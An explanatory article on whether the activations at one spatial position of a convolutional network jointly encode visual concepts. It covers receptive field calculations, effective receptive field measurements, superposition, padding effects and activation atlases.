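# Do neurons that share a receptive field jointly encode concepts in convolutional networks?

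## What the hypothesis claims

A convolutional neural network processes an image through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers (activations) from those of the layer below. Training adjusts the weights in those layers until the network performs a task well, such as naming the main object in a photograph. Nobody specifies which activations should represent wheels or windows. To understand how a trained network identifies a car, researchers therefore have to find out, for example, which of the many thousands of activations in a middle layer carry the information that one part of the image shows a wheel.

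The hypothesis is that the activations a layer computes for a single location in the image jointly encode the visual concept there. "Wheel" would then be a pattern over many activations, and no single one would have to mean "wheel". Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) stated this hypothesis for the parts of vehicles and tested it by clustering in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*. Later papers use it as a working assumption. *Respect the model* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2024) bases a method for explaining classifications on it, and *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) calls the joint activations at one location the "natural unit" for analysing concepts. "Concept" has a loose meaning in this literature. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) takes it to mean any notion that ordinary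 language can describe, such as "ear" or "fluffy", and for images, a meaningful region.

### Channels, units and position vectors

The output of a convolutional layer is a block of numbers with a width, a height and a depth. Width and height form a grid of positions laid over the image, and depth counts the channels. A channel is one learned filter, a small array of weights that the layer applies at every position of the grid without changing them. The activation of channel k at position p is

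a(k, p) = f( b(k) + Σ w(k, c, s) · x(c, p + s) )

where x is the incoming block, c runs over its channels, s runs over the small shifts that the filter covers (nine of them for a 3 × 3 filter), b(k) is a constant, and f is a simple nonlinear function. The usual choice for f is the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

A unit is one channel at one position. The position vector at p lists the activations of all the channels at p. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) studies a late layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier often used in interpretability research. The layer's input is a 7 × 7 grid with 832 channels, which gives 40,768 units, or 49 position vectors of 832 numbers each.

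The formula also shows why all the units at one position depend on the same patch of the image. The index k appears on the weights and the constant but not on x, so every unit at p receives the same window of incoming values and differs from the others only in its weights and constant. Each value in that window was computed from a window in the layer below, which is also the same for all channels, and so on down to the pixels. Pooling layers, which shrink the grid by taking the maximum or average over small windows, treat each channel separately but use the same windows for all of them, so they preserve this property. The units at p therefore share a theoretical receptive field, the region of pixels that can affect them, and its size depends on the filter sizes and step lengths of the layers beneath. Units in the same channel but at different positions apply identical weights to different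 patches.

A unit's theoretical receptive field includes every pixel that can affect the unit, even those that barely do. A filter may have weights near zero over half of its window, so two units with the same theoretical receptive field can depend in practice on different pixels inside it.

The position vector has several names. Han and colleagues call it a "pointwise feature vector", Wang and colleagues call it a "population response", and the teaching notes in Technica Curiosa's *Convolutional Neural Networks, Section 2* call it a "depth column" or "fibre". The term "neuron" is more confusing. Feucht and Bau (2024) note in *Neuron Interpretation* that some researchers use it for an entire channel and others for one position within a channel. Only the narrower sense fits the hypothesis, because a channel covers the whole image and has no single receptive field to share.

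### One channel or many

The simpler of the two rival views is that each concept has its own channel. There is evidence for such channels. Feucht and Bau describe Network Dissection, a method that measures how much the regions where a channel is most active overlap with regions labelled by a separate model. In a network that classifies scenes, the method found channels for aeroplanes, heads and fur. Switching off one channel that matched snow lowered the network's accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%.

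Under the joint-encoding hypothesis, a concept is a pattern over several channels, and one channel's activation need not mean anything by itself. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) compares this to text on a computer, where eight bits jointly represent each letter and no single bit represents "e".

According to Lee and colleagues, the standard way to represent a concept is now a list of weights, one for each channel. A one-channel concept is the special case in which every weight but one is zero, so the single-channel and distributed views differ over how many of the weights matter. Some researchers look for a group between one channel and all of them. *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision* (Chang, Kwon and Choi, 2023) selects a "principal subset" of neurons, and *Relating Input Concepts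 to Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (2017) uses a greedy search for the group of channels that jointly best picks out a labelled object. A single network could also use both kinds of code. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) speculates that neurons with a sharp preferred image are close to a one-cell code, while neurons with a blurred one belong to a distributed code.

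Both pictures come from neuroscience. In 2005 Quiroga and colleagues reported cells in the medial temporal lobe that seemed to respond to one person, including a cell that fired for photographs and drawings of Halle Berry and for her written name. Feucht and Bau add that one of the original researchers now doubts this line of work. The classic case for population coding is *Neuronal population coding of movement direction* (Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner, 1986). They recorded cells in the arm area of the primate motor cortex. Each cell was broadly tuned around a preferred direction of movement, so its firing alone indicated the arm's direction only roughly. When they drew each cell as a vector along its preferred direction, weighted by its change in activity, the sum of the vectors pointed in the direction the arm moved. Wang and colleagues cite this result as biological precedent. The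 precedent is loose, because direction of movement varies continuously, while a concept such as "wheel" is a category.

A toy layer with two channels shows what a pattern can do that a single channel cannot. Suppose three kinds of patch produce these position vectors:

| Patch | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Cosine similarity with the wheel vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Window | 3 | 0 | 0.71 |
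| Road | 0 | 3 | 0.71 |

No threshold on channel 1 isolates the wheels, because wheels and windows both give 3. Channel 2 can't isolate them either, because wheels and road give the same value there. Cosine similarity can, because it measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. The similarity between the wheel and window vectors is (3 × 3 + 3 × 0) / (√18 × 3) = 0.71, and the similarity between wheel and road is the same, so any cut-off between 0.71 and 1 selects only the wheels.

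Adding the channels would also work here, giving 6 for the wheel and 3 for the others, but it can fail when contrast changes. A faint wheel at (1, 1) has a sum of 2 and a high-contrast window at (9, 0) has a sum of 9, which puts them in the wrong order, while their cosines stay at 1.00 and 0.71. This is the intuition behind treating a concept as a direction, where the vector's direction gives the content and its length gives something like intensity or confidence. Black and colleagues show that the intuition has limits. When they scaled up one layer's activations for a picture of a cougar without changing their direction, the network changed its answer to cheetah, because the nonlinear layers further up are sensitive to length, which cosine similarity ignores.

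### Polysemantic units and superposition

The function f acts on each channel separately, which sets the channels apart from arbitrary mixtures of them. This may lead training to give each independent feature, such as a wheel, its own channel instead of spreading it over several. Black and colleagues call this the "privileged basis" hypothesis.

Actual units only partly fit it. Many are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers usually find them by collecting the images that activate a unit most and noticing that they fall into distinct groups. Black and colleagues show a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and perhaps to boats. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* says such groups might share a subtle visual property, but considers it more likely that several features use the same neuron.

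If a channel is active for both noses and poles, other channels must help tell them apart. Black and colleagues give an example of how a later layer could do this. Neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A "car" neuron in the next layer can have a threshold so high that only A and B together exceed it. Car wheels are the only thing that activates both, so the car neuron responds to wheels even though neither A nor B responds only to wheels.

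Polysemantic units make joint codes likely but don't prove that they exist. The same layer might also contain a channel that responds only to dog noses, and later layers might rely on that channel and largely ignore the polysemantic one. Some evidence counts against this possibility. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reviews experiments in which researchers silenced units one by one and found that the damage to overall accuracy had little to do with how selective each unit was for a class. A later analysis used the accuracy drop for the worst-affected class instead of the average drop and found a weak relation (a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude), with some highly selective units critical for single classes.

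Superposition gives a more general reason to expect joint codes. A layer with d channels has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If the network represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, and the features cannot each have their own channel. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. It places red, green and blue in a plane as three arrows at 120 degrees to each other. Three features then fit into two dimensions, but some colours become ambiguous. For example, a dark red with (red, green, blue) amounts of (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon with (1, 2/3, 2/3). The ambiguity disappears if each colour uses at most two of the three arrows. More generally, superposition works when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at once.

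The overlap can be surprisingly small. For n unit vectors in d dimensions, the largest absolute cosine between any two of them is at least

√( (n − d) / (d(n − 1)) )

which gives 0.50 for the three colours. For ten times as many features as channels in a layer of 832 channels, the floor is only about 0.03, although just the most evenly spread arrangements reach it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that for such arrangements one can recover exactly which features are active, whatever the combination, as long as their number stays below something of the order of √d. Their model is an idealised one in which each feature is either on or off. It also takes the surplus of features over channels as given, and whether a particular convolutional layer has such a surplus is an empirical matter.

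The toy layer above is in superposition because it encodes three concepts in two channels, so a mix of two concepts can look the same as the third. If activations add, a patch that contains both a window and some road produces (3, 0) + (0, 3) = (3, 3), which is the vector for a wheel. However, a joint code does not need superposition. A network with fewer features than channels could still place them along perpendicular directions that are tilted away from the channels, and identifying any of them would then require combining several channels.

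### Three claims under one name

Statements of the hypothesis tend to run together three claims that can be true or false separately.

The *joint claim* says that combinations of channels encode concepts. It would be doubtful if, for most concepts, the best single channel detected the concept as well as the best combination did. The comparison has to use images that played no part in choosing the combination's weights. A single channel is a special case of a combination, so if the weights can be chosen freely, the best combination cannot do worse than the best channel on the images used to choose them. Collections of similar-looking patches are poor evidence for or against the claim, because the patches that most activate random mixtures of channels also look coherent, according to a finding cited in *Net2Vec* (2018). On a stricter reading of "encode", the network must use the pattern, and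 an analyst's ability to detect it is not enough. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, sets this standard for features in general, requiring that strengthening or suppressing a feature change the behaviour that goes with the concept. A wheel pattern would fail this standard if erasing it had no effect on the network's answers.

According to the *sufficiency claim*, one position vector is enough to encode a concept, without the neighbouring positions. Lee and colleagues find this assumption in nearly all methods that tie concepts to regions of an image. The architecture gives it some support because, as Han and colleagues stress, a position vector is purely a function of its receptive field. This limits what the vector can carry information about, but it doesn't guarantee that the vector is informative, since a channel that outputs zero for every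 image is also a function of its patch. The weights may discard whatever distinguishes a wheel from a clock, or the wheel may be wider than the patch. Evidence against the claim would be a detector that performs clearly better on new images when it can also use the surrounding position vectors.

Even if neurons that share a receptive field jointly encode concepts, their activations at a single position may not be sufficient to encode every concept. For example, a large wheel might cover four positions and appear at each as a dark arc. A pattern over several channels might identify "dark arc" perfectly at all four, and better than any single channel could, but the wheel would still be encoded only in the arrangement of the arcs, which no single position vector contains.

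The *one-concept claim* is that a single concept dominates each shared patch, so every position vector has one meaning. Han and colleagues write in an appendix that each vector "encodes a specific concept". To reach this conclusion, they took a position vector from one image, found its three nearest neighbours among the vectors of other images, and compared what the corresponding regions showed. In their illustrated case, the shared concept was a fluffy bird head. This is weak evidence for a claim about every vector, because any vector has nearest neighbours, and a person shown three bird heads will name the bird head whether or not the patches also contain a branch. In their figure caption, Han and colleagues write more carefully of "certain" vectors. The claim would be undermined if two or more concepts could be recovered at comparable strength from the vectors of a large share of patches.

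Joint codes can work even where the one-concept claim is false. For example, if four channels encode a wheel as (3, 3, 0, 0) and a tree as (0, 0, 3, 3), a patch that contains both could produce (3, 3, 3, 3). The first two channels still add up to 6, the full value for a wheel, and the last two do the same for a tree, so both joint codes work even though the patch contains two concepts. Superposition does not require the one-concept claim either, since its mathematics allows several features to be active at once, as long as they are few.

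The same patch has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the pure wheel vector, the same score as the window in the two-channel layer. A cut-off of 0.9 would reject the patch even though the wheel is present at full strength. Scoring by cosine similarity therefore builds the one-concept claim into the test, as does sorting each position vector into a single cluster.

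## Working out which part of the image the units share

To test whether a position vector encodes a wheel, researchers have to know which pixels the vector depends on. They can calculate the theoretical receptive field from the architecture with simple arithmetic. They have to measure the effective receptive field, because it also depends on the trained weights and the image. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, use "effective receptive field" for everything that could influence a neuron, which is usually called the theoretical receptive field.

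### Computing the theoretical field

Two numbers describe the patches of layer l, both in pixels along one side of the image. The size r(l) is the width of a patch, and the spacing j(l) is the distance between the centres of neighbouring patches. For the image itself, r(0) = 1 and j(0) = 1. A layer with kernel size k(l) (the width of its filter or pooling window) and stride s(l) (how far the window moves at each step) changes them as follows:

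r(l) = r(l − 1) + (k(l) − 1) · j(l − 1)

j(l) = j(l − 1) · s(l)

The window covers k(l) neighbouring positions in the layer below. One of them contributes a patch of r(l − 1) pixels, and each of the others extends it by one spacing. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive an equivalent recursion that runs from the top layer down, and solve it:

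r(L) = 1 + Σ (k(l) − 1) · s(1) · s(2) · … · s(l − 1)

Each layer widens the receptive field by its kernel size minus one, multiplied by the strides of all the layers below it. A 3 × 3 filter therefore adds two pixels at the bottom of a network and dozens near the top.

VGG-16, an image classifier with a simple layout, makes a good example. It has five blocks, each with two or three 3 × 3 convolutions of stride 1, followed by a 2 × 2 pooling layer of stride 2. In the first block the size goes from 1 to 3, 5 and 6, and the pooling layer doubles the spacing to 2. The second block brings the size to 10, 14 and 16, with a spacing of 4. Each of the three convolutions in the third block then adds 2 × 4 = 8 pixels, which makes 40, and the pooling layer pool3 adds another 4. The same steps lead to pool4 and pool5. For the usual input of 224 × 224 pixels, the results are:

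| Layer | Grid | Patch size | Spacing | Overlap with the next patch | Patches wholly inside the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool3 | 28 × 28 | 44 | 8 | 82% | 484 of 784 |
| pool4 | 14 × 14 | 100 | 16 | 84% | 64 of 196 |
| pool5 | 7 × 7 | 212 | 32 | 85% | 1 of 49 |

Neighbouring position vectors are far from independent observations, because their patches overlap by r − j pixels, which at pool3 is 36 out of 44. Two pool3 positions must be at least six steps apart for their patches not to overlap. At pool5, all the patches overlap. Positions at opposite edges of the grid are 6 × 32 = 192 pixels apart, so their patches still overlap by 20 pixels, and all 49 position vectors depend on the same 20 × 20 block in the middle of the image.

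Later networks have much larger receptive fields. Araujo and colleagues list 483 pixels for the last layer of ResNet-50, 1,311 for Inception v3 and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet v2, all wider than the usual input. The figures depend on the implementation. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) gives 427 pixels for a version of ResNet-50 from another software library, so it is safer to run the recursion on the network in use than to copy a published number.

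### When units at one position have different fields

The argument that all units at one position share a field depends on every channel in a layer using the same window, which isn't the case in Inception networks. Their modules apply 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 kernels to the same input in parallel branches and stack the resulting channels into one block. Where neighbouring positions are 8 pixels apart, the 3 × 3 branch adds 2 × 8 = 16 pixels to the field's width, the 5 × 5 branch adds 4 × 8 = 32, and the 1 × 1 branch adds nothing. In the first module of InceptionV1, the fields are 27, 43 and 59 pixels wide. These fields have the same centre, so all units at a position share the inner 27 pixels, but only channels from the 5 × 5 branch can respond to anything in the outermost ring.

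In later modules with the same spacing, the fields grow but still differ in size by 16 and 32 pixels, so the mismatch matters less. The differences double when the spacing doubles. Published sizes don't reflect these differences, because Araujo and colleagues define the size for a network with several paths as the size along the largest path. For an Inception layer, that is the field of the widest branch.

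Residual networks (ResNets) also have parallel paths, since each block adds its input to its output. But the addition happens within every channel, so each unit receives both paths and all units at a position have the larger field. If a network instead stacks its branches side by side, units at the same position can have fields of different sizes.

Most layers pad their input with zeros so that the windows also fit at the border, and the patches of border positions then extend beyond the image. In VGG-16, the corner patch at pool5 starts 90 pixels outside the image on two sides, so only 122 × 122 of its 212 × 212 pixels, about a third of the area, lie inside the image. Padding cuts the patch in the same way for every channel, so the units still share a field, but that field is smaller than r(l) and no longer centred on the position. Uneven padding between branches can also make the number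 of inputs vary between outputs. Araujo and colleagues show a toy network in which one output depends on six input values and the next on five.

Squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which some networks insert between convolutions, remove locality altogether. Such a block averages each channel over the whole grid, passes the averages through a small network, and multiplies each channel by the resulting factor. Every unit then depends on every pixel, so all units in the layer share the same field, whatever their position. The loss of locality may be limited in practice, because a channel's factor is the same at all positions. Within one image, the factor changes the channel's strength relative to the others, and so the direction of the position vectors, but not where the channel is active. The effective field can also be local when the theoretical field is global. *Revisiting Neural Processes via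 Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) describes a different kind of model, a neural process, whose connections span the entire input but whose effective field stayed local after training.

### How influence fades towards the edge

*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines the effective receptive field as the region whose pixels have a non-negligible impact on a unit. It measures impact by the partial derivative ∂y/∂x(i, j), the rate at which the unit's activation y changes with the value of pixel (i, j). To compute all these derivatives in one pass, one sets the gradient to 1 at the chosen unit and to 0 at all the others, then propagates it back to the pixels using backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients for training.

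Central pixels matter more because more paths connect them to the unit. Take a one-dimensional network with kernels of width 3 and all weights equal to one. After two layers, the five pixels in the field have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths to the unit. After three layers, the seven pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. With n layers, the path counts follow the distribution of a sum of n independent random steps, and by the central limit theorem this approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve. For kernels of width k, its standard deviation is

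σ = √( n(k² − 1) / 12 )

while the theoretical field is n(k − 1) + 1 pixels wide. With kernels of width 3, a stack of 20 layers has a theoretical width of 41 pixels and a σ of 3.7. For 80 layers the numbers are 161 and 7.3. Four times the depth makes the theoretical field about four times as wide, but the effective field only twice as wide.

The derivation needs strong assumptions. It starts from a linear network with one channel per layer, stride 1 and the same weights in every layer. If the weights are random with a mean of zero, the expected gradient is zero everywhere, and the Gaussian describes the gradient's variance. To include ReLU, Luo and colleagues also assume that whether a unit is active is independent of the weights and of the gradients from the layers above. In their simulations with untrained networks, the effective field grew with depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted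 0.5. They also found that strides above 1 enlarge the effective field and that skip connections, such as those in ResNets, shrink it.

Training can enlarge the effective receptive field. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet to label the pixels of street scenes. The effective field of its top layer grew from about 100 pixels across to almost 150, but the theoretical field was 505 pixels across. The effective field after training therefore covered only about 30% of the theoretical width, or about 9% of the area if both are treated as squares.

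Because the derivative depends on the input, the effective field can also vary within a layer. *A General Decoupled Learning Framework* found that, in a network for smoothing images, the effective field was always small at strong edges, while in flat regions it grew with the amount of smoothing.

*A General Decoupled Learning Framework for Parameterized Image Operators* (2019) compared points within one network, so a single effective size for a layer is at best an average.

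### Measuring the field by covering parts of the image

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured fields without gradients. They used two networks with the same early architecture (that of AlexNet), one trained to classify scenes and one to classify objects. For each unit, they did the following:

1. They selected the images that activated the unit most, out of a set of 200,000.
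2. They made about 5,000 copies of each image, each with a random 11 × 11 patch covering a different place, in steps of 3 pixels.
3. They ran the copies through the network and recorded how far the activation departed from its original value, which gave a map of the places that mattered.
4. They shifted each map so that the position with the highest activation was at the centre, and averaged the maps.

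The resulting widths, in pixels, were:

| Layer | Theoretical | Scene network | Object network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

The measured field covers nearly the whole theoretical width at pool1 but only 37% of it at pool5. Average field sizes are similar in the two networks despite their different tasks, which suggests that the architecture largely determines them. Individual units differ more. If the ± values are standard deviations across units, as seems likely, pool5 fields of 52 and 92 pixels are both typical, and the larger covers about three times the area of the smaller.

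Occlusion and gradients measure slightly different things. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the input, and it is zero whenever ReLU has switched the unit off. Occlusion makes a large change by covering a patch of the image. Zhou and colleagues applied it only to images that activated the unit strongly, so the receptive field sizes they found describe units at their most active. Their 11-pixel patch also limits the resolution of the maps, which matters most in the early layers.

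### Measurements on more recent networks

Kim and colleagues applied the gradient method to nine trained ResNets and close variants, using 224-pixel photographs of birds, and fitted a Gaussian to each result. The theoretical fields ranged from 427 to 1,451 pixels, but the fitted standard deviations ranged only from about 57 to 97. Depth made little difference among the deeper models. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 have theoretical fields of 427, 971 and 1,451 pixels and standard deviations of roughly 64, 60 and 60. This conflicts with the square-root growth that Luo and colleagues derived. The edge of the image is unlikely to explain the lack of growth, since the shallower ResNet-34 reached 97 on the same photographs.

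Kim and colleagues also found a checkerboard pattern inside the Gaussian. When a kernel of odd width moves in steps of two, its windows overlap on some pixels and not on others, so adjacent pixels can have considerably different influence.

The width of an effective field depends on the cut-off used to measure it. Luo and colleagues take one standard deviation as the radius in their theory, but in their experiments they count every pixel with more than about 4.5% of the central value. *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution* (2025), which studies a network that simulates materials, sets the limit at 1% of the maximum. For a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 64 pixels, like that of ResNet-50, these rules give diameters of 128, 318 and 388 pixels. On a 224-pixel image, the field would cover 57% of the width under the first rule and the full width under the other two.

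*FFNet* (2024) instead reports how much of the image contains a given share of the influence, using ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network with 7 × 7 kernels. A rectangle covering 7.9% of the image contains half the influence, but one containing 99% must cover 64.6%. The field has a strong centre and a long, weak tail. These percentages don't carry over to ordinary inputs, because the usual protocol enlarges the images to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. At that size, 7.9% of the area is a square 288 pixels wide, larger than a whole 224-pixel image.

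Large kernels widen the receptive field much more effectively than depth does. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) compares ResNet-101 with RepLKNet-31, whose kernels are up to 31 positions wide. In ResNet-101, 99% of the influence comes from less than a quarter of the enlarged image; in RepLKNet-31, it comes from almost all of the image. *PeLK* (2024) uses kernels at least 51 positions wide. If neighboring positions are 4 pixels apart, one layer with a 51-wide kernel adds 200 pixels to the width of the theoretical field.

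The shape of the receptive field changes as well. *UniConvNet* (Wang and Xi, 2025) reports that two large-kernel networks, SLaK-T and UniRepLKNet-T, have wide fields that are not Gaussian, with influence that is either strong in unexpected places or similar at very different distances from the centre. Assuming that a position vector mostly reflects the middle of its patch is therefore risky for such networks.

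### Which field to use

The effective field is a better guide than the theoretical field for displaying patches. A crop of the full theoretical field at VGG-16's pool5 would show nearly the entire image and give a viewer little idea of what the units respond to. The crop should be centred on the field, whose centre for position u (counted from 0) at pool5 is pixel 15.5 + 32u along each axis.

*Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (Long, Zhang and Darrell, 2014) supports showing the centre of the receptive field. Its experiment used an AlexNet-type network whose third to fifth convolutional layers have theoretical fields 99 to 163 pixels wide. Long, Zhang and Darrell replaced every 16 × 16 patch of an image with the average of patches from other images, choosing those whose position vectors were most similar to the original patch's. The tyres of a bicycle and the eyes of a cat reappeared in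 their proper places, although 16 pixels is a small fraction of each field. But a 16-pixel crop can mislead, because it hides surroundings that influenced the vector. A reasonable compromise is to crop at a measured effective size, state the cut-off, and mark the outline of the theoretical field.

Masking is an alternative to cropping. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, trace a network's prediction back through a chosen channel and show only the relevant pixels. This avoids cropping to a fixed square, but the mask depends on the channel and the predicted class, so it doesn't show what the whole position vector responds to.

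Both the theoretical and the effective receptive field help in judging whether a concept fits into the patch. The theoretical field sets the upper limit. A wheel 70 pixels wide doesn't fit into the 44-pixel patches of pool3, so no unit there can depend on all of it. The wheel does fit into the theoretical 100 pixels at pool4, but the units may not use all of it. If the effective field is about half as wide as the theoretical one, as Zhou and colleagues found in the middle layers of their networks, the rim of the wheel will have little weight. Even when a concept doesn't fit, a unit could still detect it from a part, such as the wheel's spokes.

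The claim that two units share a field should refer to the theoretical field, which doesn't depend on the weights. Effective fields vary with the unit and the image, and averaging can hide this variation. Kim and colleagues, for example, average all the channels at a position before computing the gradient, so their result applies to the position as a whole and can't show whether its units depend on the same pixels. Testing that would require computing a separate gradient map for each unit on the same images and comparing the maps.

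## Sampling activations from images and positions

A single position vector can't show that a pattern over channels stands for wheels. That takes many vectors from many images, some with wheels and some without. Researchers collect them in roughly the following way:

1. Choose a trained network and a layer whose patches are large enough for the concepts of interest.
2. Choose a set of images.
3. Choose one or more positions on the layer's grid for each image.
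4. Run each image through the network up to the chosen layer and save the activations of all channels at the chosen positions.
5. Store the image's name and the row and column of the position with each vector.
6. Normalise a copy of the vectors and keep the originals, because scaling to unit length destroys information that nobody can recover afterwards.

The result is a table with one row per vector and one column per channel. Step 5 lets us look up the patch that produced any row. In VGG-16's pool3, the patch centres start at pixel 3.5 and lie 8 pixels apart, so the patch for position (10, 14) is centred at pixel (83.5, 115.5). *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* (2017) uses a mapping of this kind to compare pool4 vectors with hand-labelled object parts. It allows some distance between the mapped point and the label because the two never coincide exactly.

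### Why vectors from all positions can form one dataset

In the table, a vector from the top left of one photograph and a vector from the bottom right of another are two observations of the same variables. Weight sharing justifies this. A channel applies the same weights everywhere, so a patch that moves by a whole number of grid steps produces the same activations at its new position. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) treats the vectors from all positions as points in one space, with one dimension per channel. This would make no sense in a fully connected layer, where every unit has its own weights.

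The argument assumes a unit's whole input comes from the image. Near the border, part of the input is padding zeros, and some channels respond to them. Suppose the toy layer from the first section has a third channel that fires only next to padding. A wheel in the interior gives (3, 3, 0), a wheel at the border (3, 3, 5), and road at the border (0, 3, 5). The border wheel has a cosine similarity of 0.65 with the interior wheel, but 0.89 with the border road. A clustering algorithm could easily put the border vectors in their own group, whatever their patches show.

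Such channels exist in real networks. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) estimates that 1% to 3% of a network's complexity goes to the edge of the image. If the same share applied to channels, a 512-channel layer would have 5 to 15 of them. *Mind the Pad* (2020) shows that padding can also suppress activations in parts of the grid enough that a detector misses small objects there.

The effect reaches well beyond the border. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, froze trained networks and fitted one layer of 3 × 3 filters to predict each position's horizontal coordinate from the activations. The correlation between predicted and true coordinates was 0.74 for VGG-16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, but only 0.01 when the same filters worked directly on the pixels. The correlations were at least as high on completely black images (0.75 and 0.99), which contain no clue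 to position. The correlation also rose with depth, from 0.10 in VGG-16's first block to 0.66 in its fifth. In small networks trained from scratch, it was 0.41 with zero padding and 0.20 with no padding.

These numbers make it unsafe to assume that the same patch gives the same vector everywhere in a deep layer. But position doesn't necessarily dominate the vectors. A fitted predictor can use a small component that hardly changes the distances between vectors, and clustering depends on those distances.

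A common precaution is to skip the outermost ring of positions, but this removes only some of the vectors affected by padding. At pool3, 676 of the 784 positions remain, and 192 of these (28%) still have padding in their theoretical receptive field. The same is true of 80 of the 144 remaining positions at pool4 and 24 of the 25 at pool5. The skipped ring is probably the worst affected, since influence fades towards the edge of a field. The stored coordinates can also be used to check whether a group of vectors comes disproportionately from the outermost ring. That ring makes up 14% of a 28 × 28 grid, so a group with half its members there may be an artefact of padding. It may also reflect the content of the images, because skies tend to be at the top of photographs. Shifting the images by a few grid steps and recomputing the vectors would help tell the two apart.

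### Activation atlases

The best-known use of this procedure is *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019). It studies InceptionV1 using photographs from ImageNet, the labelled image collection the network was trained on. Carter and colleagues ran one million randomly chosen images through the network and saved one position vector from each, at a random position away from the edges. In the middle layer mixed4c, each vector has 512 numbers.

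They then used UMAP, an algorithm that places high-dimensional points on a plane and tries to keep similar points close together. They drew a grid over the plane and averaged all the vectors in each cell. To make an average visible, they started from an arbitrary image and changed it step by step until the network's activations resembled the average vector. If v is the average and h the vector that the current image produces at some position, the procedure maximises

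(h · v) × cos(h, v)ⁿ

The dot product alone would give an image a higher score for producing long vectors. If v has length 1, an h of length 2 whose cosine with v is 0.7 scores 1.4, while a perfectly aligned h of length 1 scores 1. Multiplying the dot product by the cosine squared (n = 2) changes these scores to 0.69 and 1, so the aligned vector scores higher.

The finished atlas is a map of small synthetic pictures. At mixed4c, one corner shows animal heads. Below it are fur, legs and feet, then bare ground, which turns gradually into beaches and water. Text, people and round fruit have their own regions. Each cell is also labeled with the class that its vectors support most. To find this class, Carter and colleagues multiplied each activation by the rate at which the class score increases with that activation, summed over channels, and averaged the result over the cell.

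These results show that averages of similar position vectors tend to look like something recognizable. They don't show that every vector does, and they include no comparison with single channels. Some of the averages also had two meanings. In a late layer, one cell that supported "great white shark" supported "baseball" even more strongly, apparently because red stitching resembles a shark's mouth. Adding a baseball to a picture of a grey whale changed the network's answer to great white shark. Carter and colleagues tried ten such patches on 1,000 images for each class in question, and about two in five changed the answer to the intended class. The network therefore uses at least some of what the atlas displays, and a joint pattern can be as ambiguous as a single polysemantic unit.

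Carter and colleagues describe several limits of activation atlases. An atlas can only show vectors that occur in the sample, so it needs enough images from the distribution of interest, although 100,000 vectors were often sufficient. The picture also depends on the layout algorithm's settings and the grid size, and averaging within a badly chosen cell can hide an important feature. The atlas does not show how activations combine, so it may have separate regions for sand and water without showing the result of adding them. Similar features appear in unrelated places in the atlases of different layers. A path that looks smooth on the map, such as one from a single fruit to many, may not be smooth in the original activation space.

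Averaging the vectors in a cell can produce a vector unlike any the network computes, because vectors that are close on the plane may be far apart in the original 512 dimensions. The centre of a cluster found in the original space is less likely to have this problem. Carter and colleagues tried several clustering algorithms but found the resulting pictures less interpretable, a judgement they describe as subjective. This is a reason to prefer the atlas for browsing, but not for testing the hypothesis.

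### One position per image or several

*Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) uses the same sampling scheme as the atlas and explains why. Always taking the central position would favour whatever photographers put in the middle, and taking every position would need too much memory. For mixed4c, which has a 14 × 14 grid, storing all the vectors from a million images would take about 400 gigabytes at four bytes per number, compared with about 2 gigabytes for one vector per image.

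The other advantage of sampling one vector per image is that the vectors are independent. Vectors from the same photograph share its lighting, scene and often its object, and neighbouring ones also share most of their pixels. If vectors from one image have an average pairwise correlation of 0.3, ten of them estimate a mean only as precisely as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 2.7 independent ones.

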